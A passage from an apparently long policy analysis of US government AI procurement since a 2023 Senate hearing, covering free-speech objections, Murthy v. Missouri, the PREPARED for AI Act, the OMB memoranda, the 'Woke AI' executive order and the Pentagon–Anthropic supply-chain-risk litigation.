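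NAIRR could cover some of the computing costs of those tests. But under the Senate bill, a small business would qualify only if it had already received federal funding or if NSF and the White House science office made an exception. A start-up waiting for its first award would usually have to pay for the tests itself.

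## The objection to government power, and the rules adopted since

Ghani, Li, Raj and Roberts assumed that the government would use AI well once officials learned how to buy it. Paul, Hawley and Shellenberger thought the main danger was the government itself, because officials could use AI to police what Americans say online.

### The speech objection

Paul (2023), in *Ranking Member Paul Opening Remarks*, pointed to two Pentagon projects from 2021. One was a request for tools to show how authoritarian governments control information at home, and Paul complained that it left out the United States. The other, Civil Sanctuary, was meant to develop AI to help social media platforms moderate more content. Its stated goal was a "more stable information environment", which Paul took to mean coordinated censorship.

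Shellenberger made most of the other claims. He said the Department of Homeland Security had created the Election Integrity Partnership, a project involving Stanford and other research groups, to censor doubts about the 2020 election. He also said the White House had pressed Facebook to remove posts, often true, about the side effects of COVID vaccines. Facebook gave in, he said, partly because it wanted help in a dispute with Europe over data transfers.

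Shellenberger was concerned that platforms already relied on AI for most of their moderation. Mark Zuckerberg had said that AI took down more than 95 percent of the hate speech Facebook removed. But that figure is for Facebook's enforcement of its own rules, and it doesn't show that government officials chose the posts.

Shellenberger qualified at least one claim under questioning. When Paul asked whether the FBI had paid Twitter to take down content, Shellenberger said it had, but then explained that the FBI was reimbursing Twitter for time spent helping the bureau, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript.

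The senators' main legal evidence was a ruling that the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit had issued six days earlier, on 8 September 2023. The court found that officials at the White House, the FBI and two health agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by pushing platforms to remove posts. Hawley told the hearing that the court had found a "clear violation", and he included the cybersecurity agency CISA among the offenders. But the ruling was preliminary, and Shellenberger correctly wrote that the judges had cleared CISA. They reversed themselves on CISA in October.

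The Supreme Court took the case, as Paul had hoped, under the name *Murthy v. Missouri*. In June 2024 the justices voted six to three to overturn the Fifth Circuit's ruling. They held that the two states and five social media users who sued had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the case. The users hadn't shown that pressure from officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had probably caused the restrictions on their posts and would do so again. The Court therefore didn't decide whether the officials had broken the law or whether Paul's account of what they did was accurate. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, it had unanimously confirmed Paul's principle that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech.

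Paul said he had nothing against contract rules but doubted that they could restrain agencies that hide their work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had refused to give him unclassified documents, and he asked how he could write rules for an agency whose budget he didn't know. Shellenberger said he had approached 50 or 60 organisations, most of them with some government funding, about their work on online content, and none had agreed to an interview.

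A more basic problem with using contracts this way is that the agency itself enforces them. If an agency orders a tool for tracking dissent, the vendor fulfills the contract by delivering it. Someone outside the agency, such as Congress, an auditor or a court, has to find out about the purchase and be able to stop it.

Li shared some of this concern. In her written statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, she warned that technology for preventing hospital infections could one day become a form of surveillance.

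Citing the Federal Trade Commission, Shellenberger nevertheless asked the committee to use the government's buying power to give people their own AI filters, so that they could decide what to block. He didn't explain how this would work. An agency could buy filters and give them away, or it could refuse to buy from companies that don't offer them. The second option would use federal contracts to change products for everyone, which was also Peters's idea.

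### The PREPARED for AI Act

Peters introduced the PREPARED for AI Act in June 2024 with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. The bill included much of what Ghani and Li had proposed. Contracts for high-risk uses, those affecting people's rights or safety, would have to cover the system's purpose and risks, testing, rights to government data, protection of that data, and reporting of harmful outcomes. Vendors would also have to document the types of data they used, how they evaluated the system, and its known limitations.

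The bill also barred agencies from buying or using AI to read emotions from people's faces, to give people social scores, or to sort people by biometric data and act against them on that basis. The last ban had an exception for estimating age in investigations of child sexual abuse. None of the bans covered the monitoring of online speech, so the bill did not address Paul's main complaint.

Two voluntary pilot programmes would have given agencies some of the flexibility Roberts wanted. One, capped at $25 million, would have let them buy commercial technology in three phases. The other, capped at $10 million, would have covered research and prototypes and allowed a follow-on contract if the first project succeeded. Both would have expired five years after the purchasing rules changed to allow them.

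The committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 3 on 31 July 2024. Paul, Lankford and Rick Scott of Florida voted against it. Four absent Republicans, including Hawley, recorded their opposition, but their votes did not count. No Republican on the committee supported the bill, despite Tillis's sponsorship. It died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The case for the bill depended partly on Peters's theory that federal standards would spread. In its report, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cited an AI model for assessing drug addiction that had wrongly denied painkillers to patients in severe pain. Several states used the model, but the bill covered only federal agencies, so it would have helped those patients only if the vendor had also changed the product it sold to other customers.

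### The White House memoranda

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues memoranda on how agencies must buy and use AI, acted without waiting for the bill. In its first memorandum, M-24-10, issued in March 2024, OMB required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, the posts that Peters's earlier bill would have created and that Lankford had mocked. Agencies also had until December 2024 to put safeguards on AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The safeguards included testing in realistic conditions, independent evaluation and continued monitoring.

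M-24-18 followed in September 2024 and covered purchasing. It told agencies to protect government data, avoid depending on one supplier, and get enough information from vendors to manage these risks.

In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced the two memoranda with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchasing. M-25-21 kept much of the earlier policy, including the chief AI officers and the public lists of how agencies use AI. It merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI. Agencies must still test these systems in advance, assess their effects, monitor them, keep people in charge and offer appeals.

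But M-25-21 dropped specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination, to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and to let them opt out where practicable. All five witnesses had supported telling people about AI's part in such decisions. Both new memoranda also added a preference for American AI.

M-25-22 requires contract terms on intellectual property, privacy, the use of government data and dependence on a single vendor. It directs agencies to ask vendors for clear prices and for data and models that the agency can move elsewhere. Agencies must also bring together staff with technical, legal and purchasing expertise. GAO found that M-25-22 only encourages agencies to test a product before signing the contract, one of Raj's main recommendations.

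The memoranda do little to address Paul's concerns. All four exempt national security systems, which probably include much of the secretive defence and intelligence work he was worried about. An agency's own chief AI officer can also waive the safeguards for high-impact AI.

Even outside national security, agencies were slow to share what they learned. OMB wanted them to pool knowledge about AI purchases in an online collection run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. In April 2026, GAO reported that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined, including GSA itself, was systematically collecting lessons to share. Officials said their agencies' policies didn't require it. An agency that had found a good contract term on data rights might therefore never pass it on. GAO recommended that all four agencies change their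 policies, and they agreed.

This was a modest request, since federal AI use had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. If agencies don't reuse each other's terms, vendors face different demands from each, and the government is less likely to create the common standard Peters wanted.

### Rules about what a model says

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if the models follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not favour "ideological dogmas", of which the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers also must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for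 them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

The order's defenders can argue that every buyer chooses its own tools, and that citizens deserve accurate answers from models their taxes pay for. The order covers only what agencies buy, and it cautions against regulating how models work in the private market. This distinction matters legally because the Supreme Court ruled in 2013, in a case about funding for AIDS programmes, that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the programme it funds.

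Deciding what counts as neutral is difficult. Ghani had told senators that building an AI system takes hundreds and sometimes thousands of design choices, and that no system is inherently unbiased. A contracting officer who has to judge neutrality faces much the same problem as the witnesses did when Lankford asked them to define responsible use.

OMB's December 2025 guidance, M-26-04, avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on documentation. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, resources for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as results from bias tests. Several of these documents resemble the disclosures Li wanted, though her reasons were different.

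The order uses the method Peters described, with standards he might not have chosen. But it is unlikely to affect other customers much, because a vendor can often change a model's answers just by giving the government's version different instructions. The documents are more likely to reach other customers, since a company that has written them for one customer can easily give them to others.

GSA went further in March 2026 with a draft clause for AI sold through its government-wide contracts. The draft required vendors to use American AI systems and repeated the neutrality principles. It also gave the government a licence to use a system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. GSA extended the comment period into April. The draft was not binding, but it would have required companies that limit the use of their general-purpose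 models to drop those limits for government customers. By then, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in court over the same issue.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025, the Pentagon signed other transaction agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other companies. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

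In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

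Trump and Hegseth responded over the following days by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and designating the company a supply chain risk. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude.

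Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. It also accused the government of punishing the company for its views. The Pentagon argued that a restricted model might fail during a military operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued that a company embedded in military systems couldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

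The Pentagon could have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought from another company. The harder question was whether rejecting a contract term makes a company a security risk. Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a security risk, so the company challenged him in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

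The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against interfering with how the military gets AI during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

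On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s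 Case Next?*, 2026). Anthropic therefore entered December shut out of Pentagon work, but it had Lin's ruling against the wider ban.

The dispute fits Peters's argument poorly. He expected the government to demand more safeguards than companies offered, but here it demanded fewer. Anthropic refused, although it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, so even a very large buyer can't always get its terms. The changes that did occur were mostly limited to government versions. Anthropic had relaxed its terms only for national security customers, and the Pentagon was rolling out models tuned for military use as it moved classified work off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

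The ban on contractors, which Lin blocked, would have reached much further into the private sector than any contract term. It threatened companies with the loss of military business if they dealt with Anthropic at all.

Paul's fear looks more plausible after these events, although he had worried about secret pressure on social media companies and this was a public contract dispute. One court found that the government had punished a vendor for its opinions, and another disagreed. Anthropic's terms also limited surveillance of Americans, a concern close to Paul's own, and the government wanted that limit removed. The Pentagon says it asked only for lawful uses, so the law would still protect people. Whether that is enough depends on how well the law covers AI surveillance and whether anyone outside the Pentagon can see what it is doing.

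### Procurement and legislation

Li had told the committee that procurement could shape AI sooner than any law from Congress, and she was right about the timing. OMB issued its first memorandum six months after the hearing. By early December 2026, Congress had still passed no law regulating frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals, none of which had become law.

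But the next administration can also replace a memorandum quickly, without a vote in Congress. M-24-18 was due to cover solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, and its replacement came out on 3 April. GAO dates the end of M-24-18 to an executive order Trump signed in January, which would mean the 2024 purchasing rules never applied to any solicitation.
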